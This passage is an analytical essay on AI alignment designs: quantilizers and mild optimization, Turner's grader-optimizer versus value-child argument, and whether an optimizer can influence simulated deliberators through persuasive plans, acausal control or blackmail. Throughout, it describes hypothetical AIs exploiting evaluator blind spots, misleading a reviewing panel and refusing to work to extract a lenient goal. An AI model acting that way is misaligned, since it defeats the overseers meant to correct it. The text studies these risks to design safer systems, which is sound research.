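Separate choices can also combine to create a more serious risk. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any one choice up to ten times as likely as planners would, so over ten choices it can make a particular combination up to 10^10 times as likely. If planners would arrive at a disastrous combination of ten zoning decisions once in a trillion cases, using the quantilizer separately for each decision could raise the chance to 1%, even though no single decision looks unusual. A more extreme example is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but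 a million of them could encode a dangerous AI, which another computer might record and run.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, ten choices at q = 0.1 cause at most ten times the harm that planners would cause. The factor of 10^10 applies when harm depends on the combination of choices, and designers rarely know in advance which case they face.

They could instead treat the whole sequence as one option, but then each choice would improve less. Suppose the machine picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and aims for a high sum, and in the base distribution both numbers are random. If it picks each number separately from the top eighth, the numbers average 0.94, but it may do up to 64 times the harm of the base distribution. If it picks a pair from the top eighth of all pairs, it does at most 8 times the harm, but the numbers average 0.83.

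A different weakness appears when ordinary options have large hidden effects. Half of the planners' proposals might have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100 points, which cancel out on average. If the panel happens to rate the harmful ones slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will always choose a harmful one. The bound still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the benefit that used to balance it is gone. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions and designers know only their average, no method except plain imitation has any guarantee.

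Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulations: a car in a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and a pinball game. In the pinball game, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to prevent. In each simulation, Carey compared a system that imitated all the recorded human play, quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring play, and a system that learned to maximize the score. The maximizer exploited a flaw in the score every time, and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. But the quantilizers clearly improved on plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two simulations. One of those was pinball, the only case in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Part of the explanation may be that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while these systems only approximated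 one from a limited number of recordings. The experiments are stronger evidence for limiting the search than for using quantilizers to do better than people.

### Deciding how hard to search

The guarantee doesn't specify q, but Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) offers a way to choose it. Suppose designers know that the panel's ratings of ordinary plans are wrong by at most k points on average, but not where the errors are. A quantilizer can multiply that average error by at most 1/q, so the true value of its choice is, on average, at least the average rating of the top fraction minus k/q. Taylor shows that someone who prepares for the worst pattern of errors consistent with k should use a quantilizer, or do nothing if the best guarantee from any q is worse than inaction.

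The best q then follows from k. Suppose ratings of the planners' proposals are normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the average error is half a point:

| Fraction q | Average rating of the choice | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.2 | 64.0 | 2.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 0.05 | 70.6 | 10 | 60.6 |
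| 0.01 | 76.7 | 50 | 26.7 |

The machine should choose from about the top tenth. If the designers reduced the average error to a twentieth of a point, it could choose from the top 1.5% and guarantee about 72 points. More accurate ratings justify a harder search, but making the panel ten times more accurate raises the guarantee by less than ten points.

Choosing at random can be rational when the aim is a guarantee, even though a random mixture of options never has a higher expected value than the best option in it. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* mentions this standard objection to randomizing agents before it turns to robust methods, which prepare for unfavourable cases. Suppose plan A is worth 10 points on one possible account of people's values and nothing on another, and the reverse is true of plan B. Neither plan guarantees any points, but tossing a coin between them guarantees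 an expected 5 points on either account.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns from rewards, some of which are false. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, and stays there. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, one state in 10,000 gives a false reward, and at least 1% of states appear to give 0.99 or more. With a threshold of 0.99, at most 1% of the eligible states give false rewards, so the agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.98. An agent that maximized observed reward would go to a state with a false reward if that reward were the highest, and its true reward there could be 0.

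Gillen (2023) argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that limits of this kind make it easier to specify values well enough. A maximizer needs ratings that are right wherever its search might lead. A soft optimizer, Gillen's term for an agent that limits its own optimization, needs ratings that are right on average in ordinary cases, and should also have information about how reliable they are. More specifications meet the soft optimizer's requirements, so designers have a bigger target to hit. To keep its risk below 1%, the city's machine needed blind spots rarer than one plan in a billion, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can tolerate one in 100,000.

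*Desiderata for Normalizers*, a post from a MIRI summer programme, also lists this kind of tolerance as one of its aims. Its example is a programmer who writes a slightly different utility function depending on whether lunch was a sandwich or a salad. A well-designed agent should behave basically the same in both cases.

Gillen would measure reliability with a generalization bound, an upper limit on average error that designers can calculate from examples they kept out of training. The agent considers every utility function consistent with that limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In an illustration with 40 policies, the resulting fraction falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about values improves. Sometimes the best policy leaves out the highest-rated options because their ratings are too uncertain, so it is not a quantilizer. Gillen thinks the most novel part is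 that designers can calculate the limit instead of guessing it.

A bound that Laidlaw and co-authors presented in 2025 gives designers another way to calculate how far to limit the search. If ratings are normally distributed and their correlation with true value is 0.9, the guarantee is greatest when the machine picks from about the top fifth of ordinary plans. With a correlation of 0.99, it is greatest at around the top 3 or 4%. The case for a moderate search therefore doesn't depend on assuming that errors are independent.

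These calculations all need an estimate of how far the ratings are from the true values. Designers can get that estimate for ordinary software by testing it, but they have no real century of deliberation to test the panel against. They may therefore have a good estimate of the panel's accuracy on simple questions that everybody already agrees on, but none for the questions they built it to answer. Gillen acknowledges that training data covers only outcomes people can evaluate, and that a tight limit will tempt people to bypass it.

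### When feedback can be wrong at every level

A quantilizer needs a base distribution and a way to rate options, and designers can get either wrong. Demski's recursive quantilization, which he first proposed in 2018, leaves these choices open to correction. One version has a hierarchy of question-answering systems. To build a better system, the designers ask one existing system which range of new systems would be safe to choose from, and another how to measure their quality. They then quantilize by picking at random from the best-scoring part of the safe range. The new systems help answer the same two questions at the next level.

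Demski's reason is that no source of feedback is fully reliable. The residents may misjudge a plan, and may also be wrong about how to judge plans. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he says people should be able to give feedback on both a system's answers and how it reaches them, and that every part of the system that can adapt should be open to such feedback. He also wants the system to generalize from feedback. If residents reject an argument because it relied on flattery, the system should treat other flattering arguments with suspicion. His earlier model did not meet all of these requirements, since it gave people no way to comment on the whole process and had no method for reinterpreting feedback that turned out to mean something else.

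The approach seems well suited to a simulated reflection, where a mistaken standard can block criticism of itself. But each level makes another choice, so the factors can multiply here as well. Three levels at q = 0.1 could make some sequence of bad choices a thousand times as likely as it would be under the original distributions. Demski hopes that later levels will correct earlier ones faster than these risks accumulate. Like Christiano's basin of attraction, this depends on starting close enough.

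### Caution based on uncertainty

A machine can also keep searching for the best plan but change how it rates plans. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, for example, shrinks unreliable ratings towards the average. When the designers' assumptions are right, this removes the optimizer's curse completely. Each corrected rating is already the average true value of plans with that rating, so having the highest one is no further evidence of error. On average, the chosen plan will be as good as its corrected rating, however many plans the machine searches.

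A fuller Bayesian correction can handle blind spots if the designers know roughly how common they are. Suppose ratings of sound plans are accurate and follow a standard normal distribution. One plan in a million is in a blind spot, and its rating is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A plan rated 4 then has less than a 0.1% chance of being in the blind spot. The chance is about 6% at a rating of 5, 94% at 6, and almost 100% at 8. A machine using this correction would treat a rating of 8 as a sign that the plan is in the blind spot. If plans there are bad, it would choose one rated between 4 and 5 instead, without needing to know where the blind spot is.

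Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because a wide search will find flaws in the prior. Suppose the designers wrongly believe that only one plan in a billion is in a blind spot. The machine will assign a plan rated 6 a 2% chance of being in one, when the true chance is 94%. A test of a few thousand plans would probably not expose the mistake. The correction still prevents the worst choices, since the machine continues to reject plans rated 8, but the protection is only as good as the designers' knowledge of very rare errors, which they have the least chance to study.

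The machine could also be deliberately pessimistic, subtracting several standard deviations of uncertainty from each rating, and more when it considers more plans. For a few million independent plans with normal errors, subtracting about five standard deviations would be enough to offset even the largest overestimate. Another argument for pessimism about unfamiliar plans is that people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so a large random change is much more likely to make things worse than better. But this approach requires an accurate estimate of each rating's uncertainty, and errors are often more extreme than a normal distribution predicts.

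*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies cautious decisions in fields such as medicine, where never acting is useless and always choosing the option with the best average outcome risks serious harm. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction that contains the right answer in, say, 99% of cases. The errors don't have to be normally distributed. But the 99% applies to new cases that resemble the old ones, and a search for the highest rating doesn't produce such cases. Out of a million ordinary plans, the panel could overrate 10,000 so badly that their true values lie below the whole range. If the city builds the plan whose range has the highest lower end, it will probably choose one of those. The method makes the panel's advice more useful but doesn't solve the problem of optimizing for it.

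### What happens when the AI becomes certain

Uncertainty about T can also make an AI cautious. Suppose the city's AI isn't sure whether the simulated residents would approve of surveillance. It predicts that they would rate plan A 60 either way. Plan B involves a lot of surveillance, and the AI estimates a 70% chance that they would rate it 95 and a 30% chance that they would rate it 0. Plan B has the higher expected rating, 66.5, but a risk-averse AI would choose plan A.

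Forethought, a research organisation, favours a form of risk aversion in which each further gain is worth less than the last. An AI with this kind of risk aversion can still maximize expected utility. For example, it could maximize the expected square root of the rating, which would give plan A a score of about 7.7 and plan B about 6.8.

But suppose the AI learns that the residents, as the designers have defined them, really would rate plan B 95. The square root of 95 is about 9.7, so the AI now chooses plan B. Taking square roots makes gambles less attractive but doesn't change which certain outcome ranks first. If the simulated residents like surveillance only because of a modelling error, taking square roots no longer protects the city, as in Yudkowsky's heroin example.

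Uncertainty also gives an AI a reason to ask people. If a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting at once has an expected value of −2. Asking someone who knows which it is, and acting only if they approve, has an expected value of 6. An AI that is sure the plan is worth 10 expects to gain nothing by asking, even if it is sure only because T is wrong.

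The designers might try to keep the AI permanently unsure. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence can reduce the uncertainty, people's protests can't reduce it either, so the AI has no reason to listen to them. Alternatively, the AI could avoid any plan that would be terrible under any of a very wide range of possible values, in the hope that the range includes the true ones. He expects such an AI to do nothing, since almost every plan is terrible by some standard. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the search would exploit mistakes in how they had defined "safe".

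A quantilizer doesn't have this particular problem. Its limit depends on q and the base distribution, so it still applies when the AI is certain of a wrong T. Even if the AI in the city example knew exactly how the simulated residents would rate every plan, its chance of choosing one from the blind spot would be at most 0.1%. Limiting the search therefore seems more dependable than relying on the AI's doubts when the error is in the definition of the goal.

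Yudkowsky calls designs of this sort "mild optimization". He regards them as a direct attack on the problem, but warns that any loophole in the definition of "mild" could allow strong optimization. The base distribution is an obvious place for such a loophole, because planners run computer programs every day and a careless model of their behaviour might make running a powerful optimizer look just as ordinary.

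It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for difficult tasks. Drawing a thousand plans and keeping the best is easy, but a q of one in a trillion would take about a trillion draws. Designers would have to replace the sampling with a more efficient search that still chose plans with the right probabilities and didn't favour the panel's mistakes. According to Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

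## The view that an agent should not aim at verdicts

A quantilizer still aims for a high rating, and its designers rely on how it picks plans to keep that aim from doing harm. In a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the aim itself is the mistake. He would build an agent that cares about the city directly, so that the panel would no longer have to withstand a search for its errors.

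### Grader-optimizers

Many alignment proposals have an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. Turner calls the actor a grader-optimizer if its main or only goal is to increase the grader's output. His examples include an AI that optimizes for what humanity would say about each possible history of the universe, and an AI that maximizes the verdict of a simulation of Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity.

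An agent can use evaluations without being a grader-optimizer. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is planning. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Developers who reward an AI in training whenever it touches a diamond also use a grader, but the trained AI may not care about the reward. A grader-optimizer doesn't have to tamper with anything. The grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after some thought, and an AI could look for plans he would have overrated even though he is dead.

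Suppose designers want diamonds, so they train an actor to propose plans that a simulated expert would expect to produce many diamonds, and the training works perfectly. In Turner's terms, the actor is aligned to the expert's evaluations and cares about diamonds only as a means to high evaluations. Even if the actor knows T perfectly, it can still propose a plan that confuses the expert into giving an enormous estimate, because that plan completely achieves the actor's own goal.

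Turner denies that such an AI has nearly the right goal. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI aligned to evaluations of diamonds would not. Here he assumes part of what he means to show, because the AI would make diamonds if the expert rated an honest plan highest. His argument therefore depends on whether the expert would rate some misleading plan above every honest one.

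Turner thinks some plan would almost always fool the grader, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length and human judgment can be exploited. Even if enhanced humans spent 5,000 years judging each plan, he expects that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them give it an extremely high score. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he thinks this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to exploit it.

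Turner also points out that simple goals don't seem to help. A superintelligent actor that can act anywhere in the world could fool a grader who only had to check whether it had planted flowers or moved a strawberry. If getting an actor to move a strawberry is about as hard as getting it to follow the whole of human values, the difficulty probably comes from the grader-optimizer design, so Turner doesn't take the design's failure as evidence that alignment in general is hopeless. He compares it to a toaster that heats the bread while a small refrigerator inside cools it, since the actor works to fool the grader while the grader works to avoid being fooled.

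Turner accepts one exception, for a grader that gives 1 to a single, fully specified plan and 0 to all others, because it leaves nothing to exploit. His claim covers graders that have to identify good plans their designers could not have written, and simulated reflection is meant to do this.

He is also sceptical of picking at random from the highest-rated plans. Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no steps. Persuading the grader directly fixes 60 of them, while launching a program that does the persuading fixes only 40. The other steps can be anything, so 2^40 plans persuade the grader directly and 2^60 launch the program, about a million times as many. A random choice among these would nearly always release a manipulative program. This is a good objection to choosing evenly among all possible plans, but a weaker one to Taylor's quantilizer, which draws on what human planners would propose.

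### Two children at school

Turner explains his alternative with the example of a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which gives what Turner calls evaluation-child. Or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives value-child. Turner assumes that either way, she gets exactly the child she intended.

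At first both children study and behave, and the mother relaxes. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting his mental model of her, which improves as he gets older. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that keeps her son near him. He starts to spend a little less time on his work and a little more in the gym. Later he studies her judgement in detail and finds that if he draws certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million, whereas a good day at school gets 8 or 9.

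Value-child also becomes very intelligent, and could discover the same thing about his mother. But drawing the symbols isn't hard work, so he has no reason to draw them.

The city's machine is in the same position as evaluation-child. It can start by proposing sensible tram networks, because those get high ratings, and move on to stranger plans as its model of the panel improves, without its goal ever changing. An observer who saw only the early years could not tell it apart from a machine that cared about the city.

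### Values that steer planning

Turner's alternative rests on shard theory, an account of values that he developed with Quintin Pope. It describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of these influences. One makes the person reach for candy they can see, another makes them plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry, and a third makes their mouth water when someone mentions candy. Removing the third would hardly change how much candy the person eats. A value of this kind can lose many of its parts and still lead to much the same behaviour, whereas a single error can produce a high score on an evaluation function.

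Turner says it makes no literal sense to maximize such a value, because it contains no number to maximize. The value guides how the agent uses its knowledge and planning ability to change the world.

He describes value-child's first morning at school. Value-child's friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in his maths class, and his desire to work hard makes him look for the cause and remove it. He asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. Value-child would probably rate this plan highly if asked, but he didn't choose it in order to get a high rating.

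Value-child's judgement has flaws too, and a clever enough argument could convince him that some useless activity was hard work. Turner thinks he would try to avoid such arguments, because deciding what to think about is also a decision, and one he makes according to his present values. Suppose he can read a book by a brilliant and unscrupulous author. He expects a 90% chance that it will improve his work by 5 points and a 10% chance that it will set his work back by 100 points while convincing him that he has never worked harder. The expected effect on his work is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 points, so he doesn't read it. A child who wanted only to think highly of his own work would count the delusion as a gain of 100 points, so he would expect to gain 14.5 points from the book and would read it.

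This protection depends on how well value-child knows himself. If he put the risk of delusion at 1%, he would expect a gain of about 4 points and would read the book. The online commenter tailcalled describes a worse case, in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would improve his concentration, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agrees that this could happen. He claims only that value-child does not look for such mistakes, so value-child should make far fewer of them than an agent whose goal rewards finding them.

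Turner also accepts that parts of an agent may deceive each other. Someone who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying it would help the economy, so that their concern for other people supports the purchase. He expects this to stop once an agent is intelligent enough for its values to reach a settlement, but he offers no proof that they would reach one.

### Where steering ends and maximizing begins

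In one of the essays, Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. It adopts the first change that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this looked like an ordinary search for a high evaluation. He asked what would have to change for the program to count as grader-optimization, if it didn't already.

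Turner first answered that the program would have to score plans by what a diamond-evaluator would say about them. He later added that the part that generates the changes would also be different. An agent rewarded for making diamonds learns to think of ways to make them, while one rewarded for high evaluations learns to think of ways to influence the evaluator. He admitted he had no exact definition, and he relied mostly on examples.

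The researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a clearer way to identify a grader-optimizer. Any planner pursues thoughts that its own mind rates highly, which is close to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. But only people whose plans are about producing the good feeling are hedonists. Similarly, an agent is a grader-optimizer if it is trying to bring about a high output from an evaluator. Turner replied that he couldn't find anything to disagree with. When he reread the essay later, he still thought it contained "a nice medium-sized insight" about how agents think.

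Another commenter doubts that steering would last. Suppose a pandemic closes the school and value-child moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes cakes all day and none of his old habits fit. A capable child would work out what those habits had been for, adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. People who think a lot about their values often do something similar, as when a kind person becomes a strict utilitarian and overrides their earlier scruples. If advanced agents usually turn their values into a single explicit goal, small errors in that goal would matter again. Turner answers in general terms that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to improve itself in a way that led to fewer diamonds, so it would have to solve a version of the alignment problem for its own successors.

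### Searching for errors in one's own concepts

Shah raised most of the main objections in the discussion. He gives the example of an AI that values diamonds and finds a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It has so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so it spends time examining whether the result would still be a diamond. Shah says one could describe this as an implicit search for errors in the AI's concept of diamonds, and asks how it differs from a search for errors in a grader.

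Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in the discussion, replied that the AI's desire for diamonds also guides how it examines the concept. It might look for savings that raise no such doubts, or refuse a small change because it foresees that a series of them would fill the universe with things it does not now consider diamonds. Turner adds that an agent with values can stumble on such errors but wants to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer wants to find them.

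That answers the objection for errors the agent can recognize. Suppose the designers meant stones with less than 1% impurity, while the AI's concept has no exact limit. The AI starts with stones at 0.1% impurity, and each new process raises the impurity by a tenth of its current level, which seems negligible to the AI. After 25 such changes, the impurity is above 1%. The AI has no wish to deceive anyone, and by its own standards it has made no mistake. Byrnes made a similar point that if the AI's understanding of diamonds differs from the programmer's, there is still a conflict between them, but a description of the AI alone leaves out the programmer. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

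### Whether good values are easier to build than a good evaluator

Shah also asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get a child who values doing difficult things, enrols in increasingly hard courses, and gets worse and worse grades. An AI's designers could make the same kind of mistake. If they reward it for a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz.

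Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, since people can love their mothers without having exactly the right value for it. He proposed starting with an AI trained on general data and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, though he thought it would be hard both to instill such values and to get good results from them. Foster argued that this approach has fewer requirements. Designers always have to give the AI the motivation they intended, but a grader-optimizer also needs a grader that it cannot exploit. Without one, the AI will do harm even if everything else goes as planned.

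Shah answers that the two tasks share a deeper difficulty, evaluating an AI's plans accurately. Designers who can't do that will reward the wrong plans in training and instil the wrong values. If they can, they already have a robust evaluator. But he admits that this argument is loose, because instilling values might require an evaluator that is only 80% of the way to being robust, while a grader-optimizer might require one that is more than 99% of the way.

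That difference could be large. Suppose trainers evaluate 10,000 plans while the AI is learning, and their judgement has a blind spot covering one plan in a million. The chance that they ever reward a plan in the blind spot is about 1%. If the trained AI maximizes their judgement over ten million plans, it is almost certain to find one. The comparison favours Turner as long as the AI does not learn to look for blind spots during training and the trainers' errors are rare and isolated. If the trainers consistently mistake quartz for diamond, a few dozen examples could be enough to instil the wrong value.

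Evaluating an AI only during training has another weakness, since the AI may become much more intelligent afterwards. Shah doubts that good values alone would keep it safe, and compares it to people who could edit their own brains, many of whom might destroy themselves through carelessness. A good grader could reject any plan that made the AI smarter without also improving the grader. A wise agent could show the same restraint, but its designers would have to instil it along with the agent's other values.

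By the end of the exchange, Foster still found direct values more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah said that, if he had to choose, he would pick a grader-optimizer, because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. That uncertainty is also the main reason for simulating reflection. A grader who can't tell whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest rating to a plan that helps people find out. Foster replied that direct values can leave such questions open too, since an agent that values helping people has to find out what would help them.

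### Where the few plans come from

Turner often contrasts a search through all possible plans with how people choose among the two or three that occur to them. Shah replied that this alone adds no safety, because any useful plan must have been strongly selected at some stage. If the agent considers only three plans, the selection happened when it thought of them. The agent could instead consider only plans similar to ones people have already tried. Shah thinks that would help for a while, but people will eventually want something new. If the agent's values select the plans, the problem is again how to instil the right values.

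Turner agrees that generating plans matters as much as judging them. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because they have spent years caring about different things. He would therefore be surprised if an agent trained to make diamonds planned to attack its own judgement, but less surprised if one trained to get high evaluations planned to attack the evaluator. Shah accepts most of this but points out that the safety then comes from each agent's training history, while Turner mostly compares their motivations. Even a machine that proposes only three plans could threaten the city if it had spent years learning what the panel overrates.

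### A simulated reflection that advises

Turner rejects any design in which an AI maximizes the rating that idealized people would give its plans, but he doesn't reject every use of simulated reflection. His argument allows an AI that works out which program wise and altruistic designers would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself down, although he gives this almost no chance of being ready in time. Wei Dai objected that a version that maximizes ratings should be at least as safe, because the idealized people could give 1 to the plan "run this program and shut down" and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed that this would work if they only had to compare text. But if they had to understand what a plan would do, they might mistake a dangerous program for the recommended one, so he tentatively still preferred the version without ratings.

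Vivek Hebbar, another participant, described how an agent could aim at the conclusions of ideal reflection without maximizing its own estimate of them. The agent knows that its judgement only approximates those conclusions. It predicts that if it searched a vast number of plans for the one it rated highest, it would probably pick one it had misjudged, so it expects a bad result and doesn't run the search. This should help with estimation error, but an agent that aims at T will still pursue whatever T gets wrong. Turner doubts that people have an idealized utility function behind their ordinary values, and thinks an agent could do without one.

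Suppose the city has an agent of Turner's kind that cares about its residents and consults the panel as an adviser. The agent faces a thousand decisions and writes three plans for each, without regard to what the panel tends to like. With the usual blind spot of one plan in a million, the chance that any of the 3,000 plans falls in it is about 0.3%. This is passive use, like the officials' questions, so for the same risk, blind spots can be more than 3,000 times as common as in a search of ten million plans.

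The agent's own judgement adds protection if the agent gives the panel only limited weight. For example, it might score each plan by adding 80% of its own rating to 20% of the panel's. A plan that the agent rates 40 and the panel mistakenly rates 100 then scores 52, and loses to a plan that both rate 70. If the panel consistently overrates surveillance by 10 points, the combined score rises by only 2, which affects the decision only when the agent already considers two plans almost equally good.

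These advantages can fade if the agent learns from the panel's verdicts, because it may gradually start to write the kind of plan the panel overrates, even without intending to. If this made its plans a thousand times as likely to fall in the blind spot, about three of the 3,000 would do so, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Designers would therefore need to watch how the panel's advice changes the agent as well as what it decides.

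An adviser is also less useful to an agent with poor judgement. The panel was supposed to supply conclusions that neither the designers nor the AI could reach unaided, and an agent that gives it 20% of the weight will often reject those conclusions along with the errors. Giving the panel more weight could let it teach the agent more but also mislead it more. Shah suggests that the agent might not need the panel to reach such conclusions. He expects a careful, reflective agent with a decent person's present values, and enough power to act on them, to do roughly what that person would endorse after ideal reflection, because it would keep thinking about what it valued. The agent would then do most of the reflection itself, and the designers' main task would be to give it good enough values to start with.

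## Whether the optimizer can influence the simulated deliberators

When Turner says that some plan would almost always fool the grader, he assumes that the grader reads the plans. Simulated deliberators don't have to read them. Designers could seal the simulation off from the AI and use only its conclusions. If the AI can influence the deliberators anyway, there is much less reason to hope that reflection will correct its own errors, because the AI can interfere with the people doing the correcting.

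### Three ways to connect the panel to the machine

The city could make its simulated residents a reviewing panel, which reads and rates each plan the AI submits. It could instead make them a sealed panel, which receives nothing from the AI, deliberates once and writes a utility function that scores every possible plan. In a third version, which Christiano had in mind in 2012, the whole computation ends in a single number that the AI tries to raise. Before it ends, the residents may do whatever they like, including building a model of the AI.

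| Design | What the machine searches over | Errors it can reach | Can it mislead the residents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing panel | Plans, including any argument they contain | Misjudged plans, and plans that impair the reader's judgement | Yes |
| Sealed panel | Plans, scored by a finished function | Mistakes in what the residents wrote | No, unless they model the machine |
| Panel that returns a number | Its own behaviour, which the residents may foresee | Mistakes in how the residents predict, reward or bargain with it | Possibly, through their model of it |

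A plan submitted to the reviewing panel is also a message to the residents. It can include a moving appendix, a selective history of the city or an argument that objections to the plan are a sign of prejudice. The machine doesn't need to understand persuasion to exploit this. If it keeps the plan with the highest rating, it will do so whether that rating comes from good trams or a misleading appendix.

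Designers can narrow this channel by limiting each plan to answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. The machine can then send only about a million different messages, none of which contains an argument, but it also has only that many plans to propose. Designers can also restart the residents from the same saved state before each plan, so that one plan can't prepare them to accept the next. Restarting doesn't help if a single plan is persuasive enough.

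### What sealing the panel protects

The sealed panel's deliberation is the same computation whatever the machine does, so no appendix can affect it. If the designers recorded the data about the residents before switching the machine on, the machine also gains nothing by manipulating the real residents, because their later behaviour doesn't change the definition.

But the residents can't revise what they wrote. Suppose their function gives a plan one point for every minute it takes off the average journey to work. They were thinking of better trams, which would cut the journey from 40 minutes to 25 and earn 15 points. The machine finds a plan that houses workers in dormitories above their workplaces. This cuts the journey to one minute, so the plan earns 39 points, loses 10 for poor housing, and beats the trams by 29 to 15. A reviewing panel would have rejected it immediately. The residents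 hadn't thought of dormitories when they wrote the function, and nobody had misled them.

Which panel makes fewer errors depends on how many mistakes reviewing the plans prevents and how many it introduces. Suppose the machine draws ten million plans, and the sealed panel's function badly overrates 50 of them. A reviewing panel would catch 49 of those errors but overrate another 20 plans because they contain arguments that corrupt its judgement. The reviewing panel overrates 21 plans and the sealed panel 50. Either number is enough to ruin the result if those plans get the highest scores. A more capable machine can write more persuasive plans, which leads the reviewing panel to make more errors. It can't add mistakes to the sealed panel's finished function, but it can get better at finding the ones already there.

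Sealing the panel also keeps out news. One participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal doubted that a self-contained process could describe everything people value, and thought that making observations must be part of the solution. If a new disease appears in the city's twentieth year, the sealed residents won't hear about it. They can write conditional instructions, but only for developments they foresee.

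Sealing the city also doesn't prevent problems that arise from the residents' own conclusions. Another commenter asked what would happen if people's real values turned out to be largely selfish. The simulated residents might realize this and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological people outside.

### Influence without a message

A commenter in the same discussion thought the AI might influence the simulated person without sending anything, through what the commenter called acausal control, or influence without a physical cause. Two calculators of the same design give the same answer to the same sum, so whoever decides how that design does addition decides what both will show. Similarly, if the simulated residents run an accurate model of the AI, the model will reach the same decisions as the AI. An AI that reasons this way could choose its behaviour partly for its effect on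 people who foresee it.

The commenter feared that the AI would use this to get a goal that was easy to maximize. Suppose the residents are choosing between a demanding utility function and a lenient one:

| What happens | Value to the city | Score the AI obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding function, and the AI works | 90 | 60 |
| Lenient function, and the AI works | 30 | 100 |
| The AI refuses to work | 0 | 0 |

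Whether the residents write the lenient function or the demanding one depends on which side adapts to the other. If they foresee that the AI would refuse to work under the demanding function, they do better by writing the lenient one, which gives them 30 instead of nothing. The AI then scores 100 instead of 60 without sending them a threat. But if the residents would insist on the demanding function whatever they foresaw, and the AI knew this, it would work, because it would score 60 by working and 0 by refusing.

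The commenter later added that this seemed a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of output the simulated people produce. The argument also applies to the sealed panel if the residents know that an AI will receive their answer and they work out in detail what the AI would do.

Another participant replied that the AI doesn't control the simulation if the simulation takes no input from it. Researchers often discuss how to keep a dangerous AI in a box, but this participant thought the program in the box had to keep the AI out. The program should take no input at all and should output its result blindly. The people inside should also avoid running the AI, just as they should avoid running any other dangerous program.

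This reply seems right about detailed influence. If nobody in the simulation runs a model of the AI, the AI gains nothing by being the kind that refuses to work. The residents may still write a more lenient function because they believe that machines tend to bargain hard. But that belief comes from their general knowledge, so this particular AI can hardly change it by deciding differently.

A later post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, reports that Christiano agreed a related objection was serious. The post withholds the objection because the forum didn't allow discussion of the ideas behind it, but the comments suggest it involves blackmail. The simulated residents would know what the AI wants without hearing from it, because its designers built it to raise the number the residents output. The common objection to blackmail without communication, that the victim can't know what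 the blackmailer wants, therefore wouldn't apply.

One participant said that blackmail threatens any AI with certain decision theories, however its designers specify its goal, and that nobody yet knew how to describe a reliable way to resist it. Another doubted that anyone could distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining, and suggested that the simulated researchers refuse to bargain with strong opponents until they understand how to do it well. The critics accepted that the problem would disappear if the simulated researchers could resist all blackmail. The researchers would therefore have to solve this problem too, and they would have centuries to work on it.

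### Why the residents might want to study the AI

Christiano said the people inside the simulation would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because "this is how you control it." They have little choice in the design that returns a number. If the process receives nothing from the AI and never models it, the number is the same whatever the AI does, so the AI has no reason to prefer one action to another.

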